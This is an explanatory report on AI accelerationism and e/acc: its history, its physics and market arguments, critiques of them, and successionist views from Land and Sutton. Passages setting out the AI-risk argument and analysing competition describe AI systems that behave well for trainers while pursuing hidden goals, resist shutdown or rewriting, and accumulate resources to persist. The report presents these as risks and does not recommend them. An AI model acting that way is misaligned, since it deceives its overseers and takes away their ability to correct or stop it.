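# AI accelerationists: what they believe, who they are, and whether arguments about AI risk persuade them

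## What AI accelerationism is and where it came from

AI accelerationism is the view that companies and researchers should develop artificial intelligence as fast as they can, with few government restraints. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and that several prominent Silicon Valley investors endorsed the following year. Its members most look forward to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do every kind of intellectual work people do. They expect AGI to help solve poverty, war and climate change, and see regulation and the fear behind it as the main obstacle.

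The word "accelerationism" is older than the AI movement and has a broader meaning. It refers to the view that people should speed up technological and economic change rather than restrain it. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes with approval a definition by the journalist Andy Beckett, who says that some accelerationists think speed is the best course for humanity, while others think there is no alternative. Evidence that fast AI development would harm people counts directly against the belief that speed is best, but someone who thinks the process cannot be stopped may accept that evidence and still see no point in resisting.

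### The history of the word

The word "accelerationism" comes from Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), in which the rulers of a distant planet pose as Hindu gods and keep advanced technology to themselves, while rebels called the Accelerationists want to give it to everybody. The British critical theorist Benjamin Noys brought the term into philosophy as a criticism in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, says that he coined it, which is true of the philosophical sense but not of the word itself. He was criticizing French thinkers of the 1970s (Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard) who had broken with orthodox Marxism and wrote about the destructive energy of capitalism with something close to admiration. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*,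 the label was part of his broader criticism of "affirmationism", a tendency he saw throughout contemporary European theory.

The passage that later accelerationists cite most often comes from Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wonder whether revolutionaries should instead go further into it and, in a phrase borrowed from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". They argue that capitalism dissolves inherited customs, loyalties and ranks more thoroughly than any earlier system, even though it keeps setting up new boundaries. Pushing further in the same direction might therefore take society beyond capitalism. Karl Marx had argued similarly in 1848, when he told an audience that he favoured free trade because it would sharpen class conflict and so hasten the revolution.

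In the 1990s the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick, took up these ideas and mixed them with cyberpunk novels and electronic dance music. Its leading figure, the philosopher Nick Land, dropped the hope of a better society beyond capitalism. He expected technology and markets, as a single self-reinforcing process, to produce machines that would surpass and eliminate humanity. The group broke up in the early 2000s. *Fanged Noumena*, an anthology of Land's writings, revived interest in him in 2011.

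Two years later, the left adopted the word. In May 2013, the website Critical Legal Thinking published Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek's *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, which opens with the breakdown of the climate and the failure of existing politics to deal with it. Williams and Srnicek argue that thirty years of free-market policy had left most left-leaning parties without radical ideas, and that a return to post-war economics would not work because the conditions that had made post-war social democracy possible were gone. They proposed taking over the technology that capitalism had built, including automation, and deliberately using it to get past capitalism. They wanted more collective control over technology, while Land wanted less human control of any kind, so by 2013 a listener could infer very little about a person's politics from the label "accelerationist".

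Noys objects to both versions for the same reason. He grants that the accelerationists were right to challenge a reflexive fear of technology on the left, but he thinks they mostly inverted that fear, making technology into a mythic force that people should merge with, and so lost sight of the practical question of who owns and controls it. His objection is stronger against Land than against Williams and Srnicek, who at least proposed an answer about control. It is also relevant to e/acc, whose members trust competition to settle who owns and controls technology.

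*The no-human future* (2026), an essay on Land, notes that a violent far-right movement also uses the word "accelerationism". Its adherents, many of them neo-Nazis, urge or commit terrorist attacks to bring society down and build white ethnostates in its place. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 gave the idea a section of his manifesto. These adherents may have picked up the term from internet circles around Land, but e/acc does not share their aims or methods.

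### How effective accelerationism began

In May 2022 a Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) to his followers. A newsletter from the same month listed four pseudonymous accounts: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay on the movement's place in the technology industry, reports that Jezos later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. Many readers asked what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called its promoters fanatics.

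A fuller statement followed on 10 July 2022, when Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which makes a case for acceleration that starts from thermodynamics. They present the text as quickly assembled point-form notes on earlier conversations and refer readers to an "original post" by another writer, Swarthy. The ideology grew out of group conversation under pseudonyms, so the movement's exact beginning remains a little unclear.

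The founders of e/acc did know that part of their thinking came from Land. A footnote in the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and the notes look forward to a "technocapital singularity", an expression from his work of the 1990s. But Land wrote about the end of humanity in the tone of a horror story, whereas the founders promise growth and urge their readers to build things.

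The other half of the name comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a critical essay on both movements, gives the example of comparing a donation to fight malaria with one to fight factory farming. Many effective altruists also came to see advanced AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity, and they championed research into how to prevent that danger. The founders of e/acc chose the name as a jab at effective altruists, with whom they also disagreed about charity. Mother Jones quotes Jezos calling donations a waste, because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a company does, and advising people to invest in "inspiring startups" instead.

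For some months e/acc remained a curiosity. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the debate about AI risk spread beyond specialist forums. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The first thousand or so signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI". The New Atlantis attributes the appeal of e/acc largely to this turn of events. Technologists had usually championed their inventions while outsiders worried, but now the inventors were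 asking for restraint. e/acc gave people in the industry who found that timid, including many who did not work on AI, a movement to join.

During 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their profiles on Twitter (now X). In November, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) described the label as fashionable in Silicon Valley circles. Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who dismissed such tags as "pronouns for tech people". Adding the label takes little effort, and although it is good evidence of sympathy, it doesn't reliably show what a person believes.

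People gave conflicting accounts of what e/acc stood for. *Palladium*'s essay describes the programme as a plan to hasten the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines. After older accelerationists criticised the newcomers on a podcast, Tan objected that technological optimism was the core of e/acc, that the movement was nonpartisan, and that he himself was a moderate Democrat who wanted as much human abundance as possible. Xenogothic, one of those older accelerationists, reports the exchange with some glee in the blog post *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), having long suspected that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism". *Palladium*'s description has a basis in the founding notes, which disclaim any particular allegiance to biological life, and Tan's account is just as plausible as a description of his own views. The label covered people who disagreed about whether humanity should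 survive, so an argument that persuaded one of them might not persuade another.

Accelerationists agreed more readily on their opponents, whom they called "doomers" and "decels". A doomer expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe for humanity, while a decel, short for "decelerationist", wants technology or the economy to slow down. Both words are insults, and accelerationists often use them interchangeably despite the difference in meaning. An environmentalist who wants a smaller economy may have no opinion about AI, and plenty of people want rules for AI because of fraud or lost jobs without expecting human extinction. The founders of e/acc also used "decel" to describe a temperament, the passive caution they saw spreading through the technology industry. They did not treat every worry about safety as a sign of that temperament. Jezos and bayeslord both said repeatedly that they supported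 efforts to align AI with human welfare and objected only to being led by fear.

In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice analysis by the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver supported the identification, and the magazine said that publishing it was in the public interest. Verdon posted a photograph under his own name the next day. By the end of the month he had appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast as the creator of the movement, and his start-up Extropic, which designs computer chips for AI, had announced $14.1 million in funding. Verdon stood to gain from the growth he urged, as did some people on the other side, including the heads of AI companies who had signed the statement on extinction.

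The older accelerationism has faded. Noys wrote in November 2025 that very few people still called themselves accelerationists in the philosophical sense, and he placed e/acc in "the upper levels of the corporate world".

### The argument accelerationists have to answer

The argument against acceleration most relevant to this report is that AI more capable than humans may pursue goals nobody intended and cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been working on this problem since 2005, long before the letters of 2023.

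1. Developers may build AI systems that surpass people at most of the work through which people now control their circumstances, such as planning, research, engineering and persuasion.

2. The goals of such a system need not match ours. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them, and a system can learn to behave that way while pursuing something else. Greater intelligence would make it better at reaching its goals, whatever they were, without making the goals any kinder.

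3. People might be unable to correct the mistake. A system could not reach its goal if someone switched it off or rewrote it, so it would have a reason to prevent both, and a system more capable than its overseers might succeed.

4. The loss could be total. If humanity died out or permanently lost control of its future, nobody would be left in a position to learn from the error and try again.

People who accept the argument need not be certain of any step. They put very different probabilities on the outcome, and many think even a modest chance of extinction justifies a good deal of caution. But the case for caution also depends on whether a delay would make AI safer and be worth its drawbacks. An accelerationist can therefore reject any of the four steps, or accept them all and argue that slowing down would make matters worse.

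They argue for speed in three main ways. The founders of e/acc argue from physics and markets that the universe favours civilisations that capture more energy, and that free competition achieves this better than any regulator could. Some accelerationists, including Verdon, believe that intelligence will have to move beyond the human body, and that it would be acceptable or even good for machines to take over from us. The most widely shared case, which doesn't depend on the other two, is that faster AI would save lives, that a rival country may get there first if one's own holds back, and that the power to restrain AI is itself too dangerous to give to anyone.

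## The argument from physics and markets

The founders of e/acc believe physics gives people a reason to speed up AI. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord start from how matter behaves when energy flows through it and conclude that society should leave new technology to the free market. The physics they cite is real, but it supports only a small part of their argument.

### From energy to capitalism

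The argument starts with free energy, which is energy that can do work, such as sunlight or the chemical energy in sugar. Using it produces entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. Jezos and bayeslord claim that matter with a supply of free energy rearranges itself in ways that capture more. They refer readers to the physicist Jeremy England for this process, which is known as dissipative adaptation. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy, by which they mean that such futures are far more probable.

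The founders then treat life, intelligence and capitalism as cases of the same process. Living things capture energy to preserve and copy themselves, and evolution favours the better copiers. Intelligence works faster than evolution, because an intelligent animal can notice within its own lifetime patterns that lead it to food or safety. People form companies and states, which the founders call "meta-organisms", and under capitalism these compete for resources. Since resources tend to go to organisations useful to civilisation as a whole, the founders count capitalism as a form of intelligence.

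The founders argue that competition is better than central direction at finding uses for things, and that regulation reduces the variety of things people try. They conclude that governments should let uses for a new technology such as AI emerge from the market, and that everyone else should help speed up the process. They call this following the "will of the universe", and they don't mind whether the resulting intelligence is biological.

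Someone could accept any of these claims without the others. Physicists can check whether matter tends to capture free energy, and economists have evidence about markets and planning, much of which predates e/acc and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. But neither physics nor economics can settle whether we ought to help the process along.

### What the physics establishes

When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction turns its motion into heat in the cloth. The laws of motion would allow the atoms of the cloth to return that heat in one coordinated push and send the ball back, but nobody has ever seen this happen. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks derived a relation that shows how improbable such reversals are. When no outside force drives the system, it reduces to a simple form:

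P(x→y) / P(y→x) = exp(Q / kT)

Here x and y are two exact arrangements of the system's particles. P(x→y) is the probability that a system starting in x will be in y after a fixed time, and P(y→x) is the probability of the reverse change in the same time. Q is the heat the system gives off to its surroundings on the way from x to y, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy, and "exp" means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets.

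If a change gives off no heat, it is as likely to run backwards as forwards. But when a ball loses one joule as heat at room temperature, Q/kT is about 2.4 × 10²⁰, so the forward change is more likely than its reversal by a factor with about a hundred billion billion digits. The relation explains well why some changes are practically irreversible. However, it compares a change only with its own reversal, which is not enough to predict which of two different futures will happen.

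England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. One bacterium in a dish of food corresponds to an enormous number of arrangements of atoms, and so do two bacteria. By averaging over them, England derived a minimum for the heat that copying must give off. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, writes the main result as:

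Δs ≥ ln(g / δ)

Δs is the total entropy produced when one replicator copies itself, including both the heat it gives off and the change in entropy inside the system, in units of k. Each replicator makes copies at rate g and falls back into the exact ingredients it came from at rate δ. The symbol ln means the natural logarithm. A replicator that copies itself once an hour and falls back into those ingredients once every thousand hours, on average, must produce at least ln(1000), or about 6.9, units of entropy per copy.

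England applied the bound to a self-copying RNA molecule from a laboratory experiment. The molecule doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years, so by his estimate the copying reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction actually releases about 10, close to the limit. DNA has a much longer half-life, around 30 million years, so it couldn't copy itself that quickly by the same reaction, which would have to release 16 kilocalories per mole.

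So copying durable things quickly must produce at least a certain amount of entropy. Producing more than the minimum doesn't guarantee more copies, just as burning extra petrol doesn't guarantee that a car moves. In *Biology and nonequilibrium*, a review of England's work, Ruelle (2015) judges its physical basis serious but says only that a replicator that gives off more heat has the *potential* to grow faster. The DNA example is also a problem for the view that speed and survival go together, because if the entropy produced per copy is fixed, a more durable replicator has to copy itself more slowly.

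Even this result may not hold for real organisms. Kolchinsky, writing in the journal that had published England's paper, extended the bound from one replicator to a population of n. He found that building one more would have to produce entropy of at least ln(g/δ) + ln n. The second term grows without limit as the population grows, but building a real bacterium produces a finite amount of entropy. Nothing can therefore both copy itself and revert to its original ingredients at steady rates per individual. Real bacteria die and decay into other substances by a separate route, and Kolchinsky argues that no universal law connects the speed of that decay to the entropy that copying produces. His objection is hard to dismiss because he uses England's own framework and assumptions. He does not dispute the Crooks relation, and he calls England's proposal "stimulating and elegant".

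The founders of e/acc rely more directly on a later paper by England, about adaptation in general. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay posted on the internet forum LessWrong, goes through its main formula, which compares two states that a system might end up in. Four things make an end state more likely:

- It is closer to thermal equilibrium, the state the system would settle into if nothing disturbed it.
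- The system can get there easily, which also means it can easily go back.
- The system dissipates more energy on the way there.
- The amount it dissipates varies less from one route to another.

E/acc took up the dissipation part of England's formula. The other three parts must be equal for the formula to support the claim that matter favours high dissipation, and they rarely are. Calculating them for a whole planet would require knowing its chemistry in such detail that the formula would save hardly any work. The essay finds no important error in England's mathematics and objects only to using it as a prophecy.

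Sunlight that lands on a tree ends up as heat, but so does sunlight that lands on bare soil, so the tree adds almost nothing to the total. Mercury has no life, yet it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as Earth does. Defenders of e/acc have a reasonable answer to these examples. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* describes life as a structure that the second law statistically favours because it releases stores of free energy that would otherwise remain unused. The uranium in a reactor is one such store, and a civilisation that mastered nuclear fusion would open a far larger one. This makes the existence of life less surprising, but it gives no estimate of how likely intelligent life is or how long it would take to appear.

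The argument is even weaker when applied to the whole universe. England's formula describes a system that receives energy from outside and gives off heat to its surroundings. Earth is such a system because it receives energy from the Sun, but the universe has no known outside source of energy. And if producing entropy were the goal, life would be a poor way to achieve it. According to the essay's calculation, dropping a mass of nutrients into a black hole as heavy as a star would produce more entropy than feeding it to any number of generations of bacteria.

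Verdon now says he wants civilisation to capture free energy and use it to grow, not waste it, which makes the black hole irrelevant. But the second law is about entropy and gives no reason to prefer putting energy to good use over wasting it, so that preference is Verdon's own.

### Fisher's theorem and what "fitness" means

To explain why variety matters, Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A type's fitness is the average number of offspring, or copies, it leaves. In a simple version of the theorem, natural selection raises a population's average fitness in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by that average. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely fitness differs between individuals.

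In a population with two equally common types, whose fitness is 1.0 and 1.2, the mean fitness is 1.10. Each type is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The theorem predicts that mean fitness will rise by 0.01/1.10, or about 0.009, in one generation. Counting gives the same result. If there are 100 of each type, the next generation has 100 of the first and 120 of the second, and the new mean is (100 × 1.0 + 120 × 1.2)/220, or about 1.109.

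If the fitness values are instead 0.8 and 1.4, the mean is still 1.10, but the variance is 0.09 and mean fitness rises by about 0.082, nine times as much. If everyone had a fitness of 1.10, the mean would not rise. As the fitter type takes over under selection, the variance shrinks towards zero and the improvement stops unless new variation appears. The founders are therefore right that selection needs a continuing supply of differences to keep working.

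The example assumes that offspring have exactly their parents' fitness and that the environment doesn't change. Fisher's full theorem is narrower than the founders' summary of it, because it covers only part of the inherited variation and only the change that selection causes. The theorem is at best an analogy for an economy, where firms copy one another and governments change the rules.

A bigger problem is that "fitness" measures only how well something spreads. The two types could be strains of a virus, with 1.2 for the more contagious one. They could also be two phone apps, one that helps people finish a task and put the phone away, and another that keeps them scrolling and so earns more advertising money to spend on finding new users. In both cases people end up worse off, even though average fitness rises exactly as Fisher said it would.

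In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon argues against a morality of maximising pleasure because it would lead to slot machines and mindless TikTok videos. But both already do well in competitive markets because customers keep coming back. If Verdon thinks they are bad, he needs a standard other than success in competition.

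Hsu also suggested to Verdon that people who worry about AI would accept as much variety as possible, provided that the chance of a disaster for humanity stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that they can't have both, because the rare, extreme events they want to prevent come from the same source as the breakthroughs they want to keep.

He has a point about technologies that nobody understands yet, since a regulator can't always tell in advance which projects will succeed and which will fail badly. But his argument is too strong as a general rule. Medical regulators let companies test thousands of drugs and still keep the deadly ones off the market, although this slows development somewhat. Fisher's arithmetic also applies only if the population survives its failures. When one start-up fails, others carry on and learn from it. But a civilisation with a 1% risk of extinction in each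 generation would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred generations, however quickly it improved.

### Markets and the costs that prices leave out

The strongest part of the founders' case is about markets and doesn't depend on physics. Millions of people each know a little about what they need and what they can make, and much of this knowledge is local or out of date within a week. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let a society use such knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin goes up, and manufacturers around the world use less of it even if they never hear about the mine. A planning office would have to find out about the mine, the manufacturers and every possible substitute. The Soviet Union tried to plan an economy in this way and had chronic shortages.

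Jezos and bayeslord also argue that information loses detail as it passes up a hierarchy, and that officials rely on simple models of how people will react to a new rule. They add that if the people at the top become corrupt, the whole system goes wrong. They don't think perfect surveillance would help, because any model a human could understand would still be too simple to steer a society. Verdon told Manifold that an AI planner would have a similar problem. However clever it was, it could take in only a limited amount of information, whereas a market is like many walkers exploring a landscape at once.

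This is a serious argument against some kinds of AI regulation. Hardly anyone could have listed in advance everything people would do with chatbots, and an office that had to approve each use would probably have refused some good ones.

Markets do much worse when the price of something leaves out part of its cost. A factory that dumps waste in a river doesn't pay for the fish that die downstream, so its products are too cheap and it makes too many of them. Some of the dangers of AI work the same way. Suppose a company could earn $1 billion by releasing a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is a terrible bargain for society. But the company can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is only 1% of that, or $500 million, so it still comes out ahead even if the courts would take everything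 it has. If the disaster killed everyone, there would be no courts to take anything. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that holds back may lose the $1 billion to one that doesn't.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take this objection much further. They accuse effective accelerationists of "blind faith in markets" and argue that competition and profit push AI developers away from safety. They also expect AI to harm the environment even if it makes industry more efficient, because people usually respond to greater efficiency by producing more. They want wealthy countries to abandon economic growth as a goal and cap resource use. Their complaint that free-market capitalism is an eighteenth-century system is weak, since plenty of old institutions work well. And someone can agree with them about unpriced harms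 without wanting an end to growth. Economists who like markets have long recommended pollution taxes, which make polluters pay and let businesses find the cheapest way to pollute less.

Verdon has moved some way towards this view. He told Manifold that he used to be for "pure decentralization" but now thinks a balance is important. He reasoned that only a few bits of information can reach the top of a society, so only a few bits of control should come back down. His example was the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, which makes one high-level choice and leaves the rest to companies. He allowed that there could perhaps be some regulation of AI, but he thought none of the current proposals had the right scope and it was best to have no regulation until people understood how the technology worked.

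A charge on dangerous AI development, or a law requiring developers to insure against the harm they might cause, would fit his description rather well. It would put a price on the risk without telling anybody what to build. But nobody knows how to calculate that price, because experts disagree enormously about the chance of disaster. Verdon sees that ignorance as a reason to wait before making rules, while someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe would rather delay building the systems. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge doesn't show which of them is right.

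### Whether competing AIs would keep one another in check

Verdon's main proposal for making AI safe is to have many AIs, controlled by many different people and groups. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in capability, since whoever was far ahead could predict and dominate everyone else. He argues that if many people, companies and countries had AIs of similar strength, none could expect to win a conflict, and all would do better by trading. He told Manifold that capitalism already works this way, turning self-interest into a kind of altruism because people and companies have to offer something that others want. If someone did use an AI to attack, others would use better AIs to defend computer networks and protect people from disease.

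If he is right, competition would solve much of the problem of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The argument has some merit. Customers abandon products that treat them badly, and companies have every reason to look for faults in a rival's AI. With many systems in use, a mistake in the values of one would do less damage. Dog breeders produced friendly animals without a theory of the canine mind, by choosing which dogs to breed, and perhaps customers could shape AI in the same way by choosing which systems to pay for.

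But customers can reward only the behaviour they see. If an AI had learned to behave well while pursuing a different goal, competition would favour it as long as its behaviour looked good. Rival companies using similar training methods could also all produce the same hidden fault.

A balance of power also protects mainly those who have power. In the 1880s the European empires largely avoided fighting one another over Africa by negotiating who would take what, but their agreements did not protect Africans. A stable peace among highly capable AIs might likewise fail to protect people who had nothing to offer them and no way to enforce their claims. The defence Verdon expects from better AI would also have to keep up with every kind of attack. That may be possible in computer security, where a company can fix a flaw within hours, but a new disease could spread around the world before anyone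 had manufactured a vaccine.

Verdon's own theory gives another reason for doubt. He believes that selection everywhere favours whatever persists. He also told Hsu that today's AIs have little or no interest in their own survival, because they start up, do a bit of work and shut down, though he accepted that this could change. If many AIs compete for money and computing power, his theory implies that those that keep themselves running and gather resources will tend to outlast the rest. Competition would then produce the drive for self-preservation that makes people afraid of AI. The comparison with dogs holds as long as people decide which systems get copied, but free competition doesn't guarantee that they always will.

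### From what happens to what people should do

Even if the universe did favour civilisations that capture more energy, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help this happen. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that nature also used to favour the deaths of many infants, and hardly anybody regrets that medicine interfered. The essay adds that someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to fall. If people can choose whether to follow the universe's preference, that preference can't be very strong.

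One of Verdon's replies is his slogan, "accelerate or die". He means that people who stand still lose out to people who keep changing, so anyone who wants their family, company or ideas to have a future should embrace technology. This is practical advice for people who already want to last, not an attempt to derive a duty from a law of physics, and the logic is fine as far as it goes. But people who are afraid of AI want to last too, and they think that rushing to build machines more capable than humans is a likely way to die. The two sides disagree about what such machines would do, and thermodynamics can't resolve that. Verdon himself acknowledged to Hsu that although those who stay the same gradually fall behind, those who change very quickly lose their resemblance to what they were trying to preserve.

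He also wants to replace ordinary ideas of good and bad with a physical measure. He argues that pleasure and pain are unreliable signals of how likely we are to survive and pass on our genes or ideas. He thinks we should aim at survival directly and measure progress by how much free energy a civilisation captures and uses, which is what the Kardashev scale ranks. He may be right about why we evolved to feel pain, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only as a warning. Doctors give morphine to dying patients whose pain can no longer help them avoid anything, and few people think this is a mistake.

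When critics object that this leaves human beings out, Verdon answers that energy is an objective quantity in physics and suffering isn't. He compares the critics to people who were angry with Galileo for taking the Earth away from the centre of things. But Galileo's telescope could provide evidence about where the Earth is, while no instrument can show that energy is what we should care about. Even in physics, somebody has to decide what to count. As England explains, the atoms of a bacterium are no different in principle from the atoms of the sugar it eats. An observer has to say which arrangements count as a bacterium before anyone can talk about copies, and another observer could classify the same atoms differently. Similarly, someone has to decide what counts as a civilisation, and which uses of energy count as growth, before anyone can apply the Kardashev scale.

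Verdon doesn't always apply his own measure. Asked to imagine a world government that controlled the only powerful AI, he told Manifold that he "would rather die" than let it happen. He argued that such a society would stagnate and might fail to stop an asteroid, but he also called it no way to live. That objection is odd if survival and energy are all that matter, because a tyranny could survive and use plenty of energy. At another point he said that people should avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future. He seems to care about freedom and suffering much as his opponents do.

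His statements about inevitability are in similar tension. He told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, but later in the same interview he said that the world is much easier to steer than most people think. He also credited e/acc with helping to prevent the over-regulation of AI. Perhaps he means that people can change the speed and route of progress but not its destination. Most people who want more caution about AI are asking for a different speed and a safer route.

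Verdon said in the interview that he had joined up with researchers from the circle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and wanted to set out his ideas more carefully in peer-reviewed papers. Some sympathisers may support e/acc without them. In the Turing Church newsletter post *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a self-described radical libertarian agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, but suspects that explaining how life and consciousness arise will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. Someone with that view could accept everything Kolchinsky says about England's bound and remain just as enthusiastic about e/acc.

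## The argument that machines should succeed humans

Successionists believe that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of the machines that might succeed them. Verdon's measure of progress is compatible with this view, since machines could capture free energy without people. But the view doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Nick Land reached it through a theory of capitalism, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton by asking what will happen once researchers understand intelligence.

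### Land's theory of capital

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land argues that capitalism runs on positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. This happens when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. In capitalism, trade pays for industry, industry produces more to trade, and each round is larger than the last. Land thinks this process has no purpose except its own growth, and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

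The philosopher Vincent Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, explains how people could lose control of something they built for their own benefit. They set up factories to get things they want, but competing producers have to put most of their profits into better equipment. Suppose two companies each start with $100 million and earn 10% a year on their capital. One company's owners spend half the profits on themselves, while the other's reinvest everything. After fifty years the first company is worth about $1.1 billion and the second about $11.7 billion. Competition rewards the owners who take the least for themselves, and improving the machinery becomes an end in itself.

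Land thinks capitalism and AI work in much the same way. In both, many attempts compete, the successful ones survive, and the gains go into better attempts. As machines take over more of the work and then more of the decisions, the process depends less on people. In *The no-human future*, Lê writes that around 1988 Land still hoped for a revolt against capitalism, but by 1993 he had come to see its technology as more destructive than any rebel. In 1994 Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

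Household consumption still makes up about two-thirds of the American economy, so people take a large share of what capitalism produces, even though competition pushes companies to invest. A factory that lost its customers would close. For Land to be right, machines would have to become customers and owners as well as workers. That could happen if AI systems ran companies that traded mainly with one another, but this is a prediction about AI that the history of capitalism so far doesn't establish.

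Land thinks it is too late to resist. Governments and the public need time to notice a problem, argue about it and act, and he believes technology is taking that time away. In his account, an accelerationist can only answer "You're finally saying that now?" once people agree that they have to do something.

Land doesn't accuse people who resist of doing anything wrong. He replied "Totally" when Lê told him it was beside the point to ask, as academics often do, whether he is in favour of acceleration. In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (2025), he says that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that don't apply, and that people can move with the process but can't command it. Lê traces this attitude to Land's lifelong attack on human narcissism. Land asks why we keep imagining that the universe revolves around us when we will all die and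 our values will die with us. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes, with some alarm, a passage in which Lê writes that Land finds the prospect of a future without humans joyful, and that all we can do for it is "simply get out of the way".

Whether people get out of the way hardly matters if nothing can stop the process, but Land's other writings suggest that they can obstruct it effectively. *Book Review*, a former Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee's essay on Land's collection *Xenosystems*, describes his theory of a "degenerative ratchet", in which welfare programmes and regulatory agencies are easier to create than to abolish. Land believes that the world would be much richer without such interference. He also told Lê that ordinary property exists only with the permission of a political authority, so a theory of capitalism has to explain how capital defends itself politically.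 Lê disagreed, because he thinks that politics can't threaten capitalism at all. If Land is right, governments can hold capital back for decades, and his argument that resistance is futile depends on whether a government can keep doing so when other countries don't.

Land also wins part of the argument by definition. He defines capital as whatever makes society accelerate, so a socialist programme that sped up technology would count as capital too. This definition rules out left-wing accelerationism, but it doesn't show that a government couldn't direct research towards goals it had chosen. Alex Williams, who co-wrote the left's accelerationist manifesto, objected in an essay for e-flux that capitalism had stopped producing radical novelty and mostly served individual consumers. The progress of AI since then has made this complaint less convincing. The philosopher Reza Negarestani makes a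 more lasting objection in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), where he attacks positions that rule out any reasons against them. If Land replies to every argument against acceleration that arguments don't affect the process, he may be right about the process, but the people arguing care what happens and still have to decide what to do.

### Sutton, Faggella and the founders of e/acc

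Sutton is much more cheerful than Land. He won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training machines through reward. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument that "digital intelligence or augmented humans" will succeed us. He argued that no government or organisation can decide on behalf of all humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

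Sutton encourages people to feel good about machines succeeding humans. Plants, animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, so parents can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Engineers could understand the minds they design and improve them deliberately, and those minds could then design others. Sutton counts this shift from copying to design as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He thinks we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified.

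Sutton also objects to keeping powerful AIs under strict control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating them as mere slaves would be unethical, and that people might regard AIs as citizens in some contexts, though he didn't mean systems such as self-driving cars. When Patel suggested that we should at least give AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. But he accepted that people try to teach their children general principles, and added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

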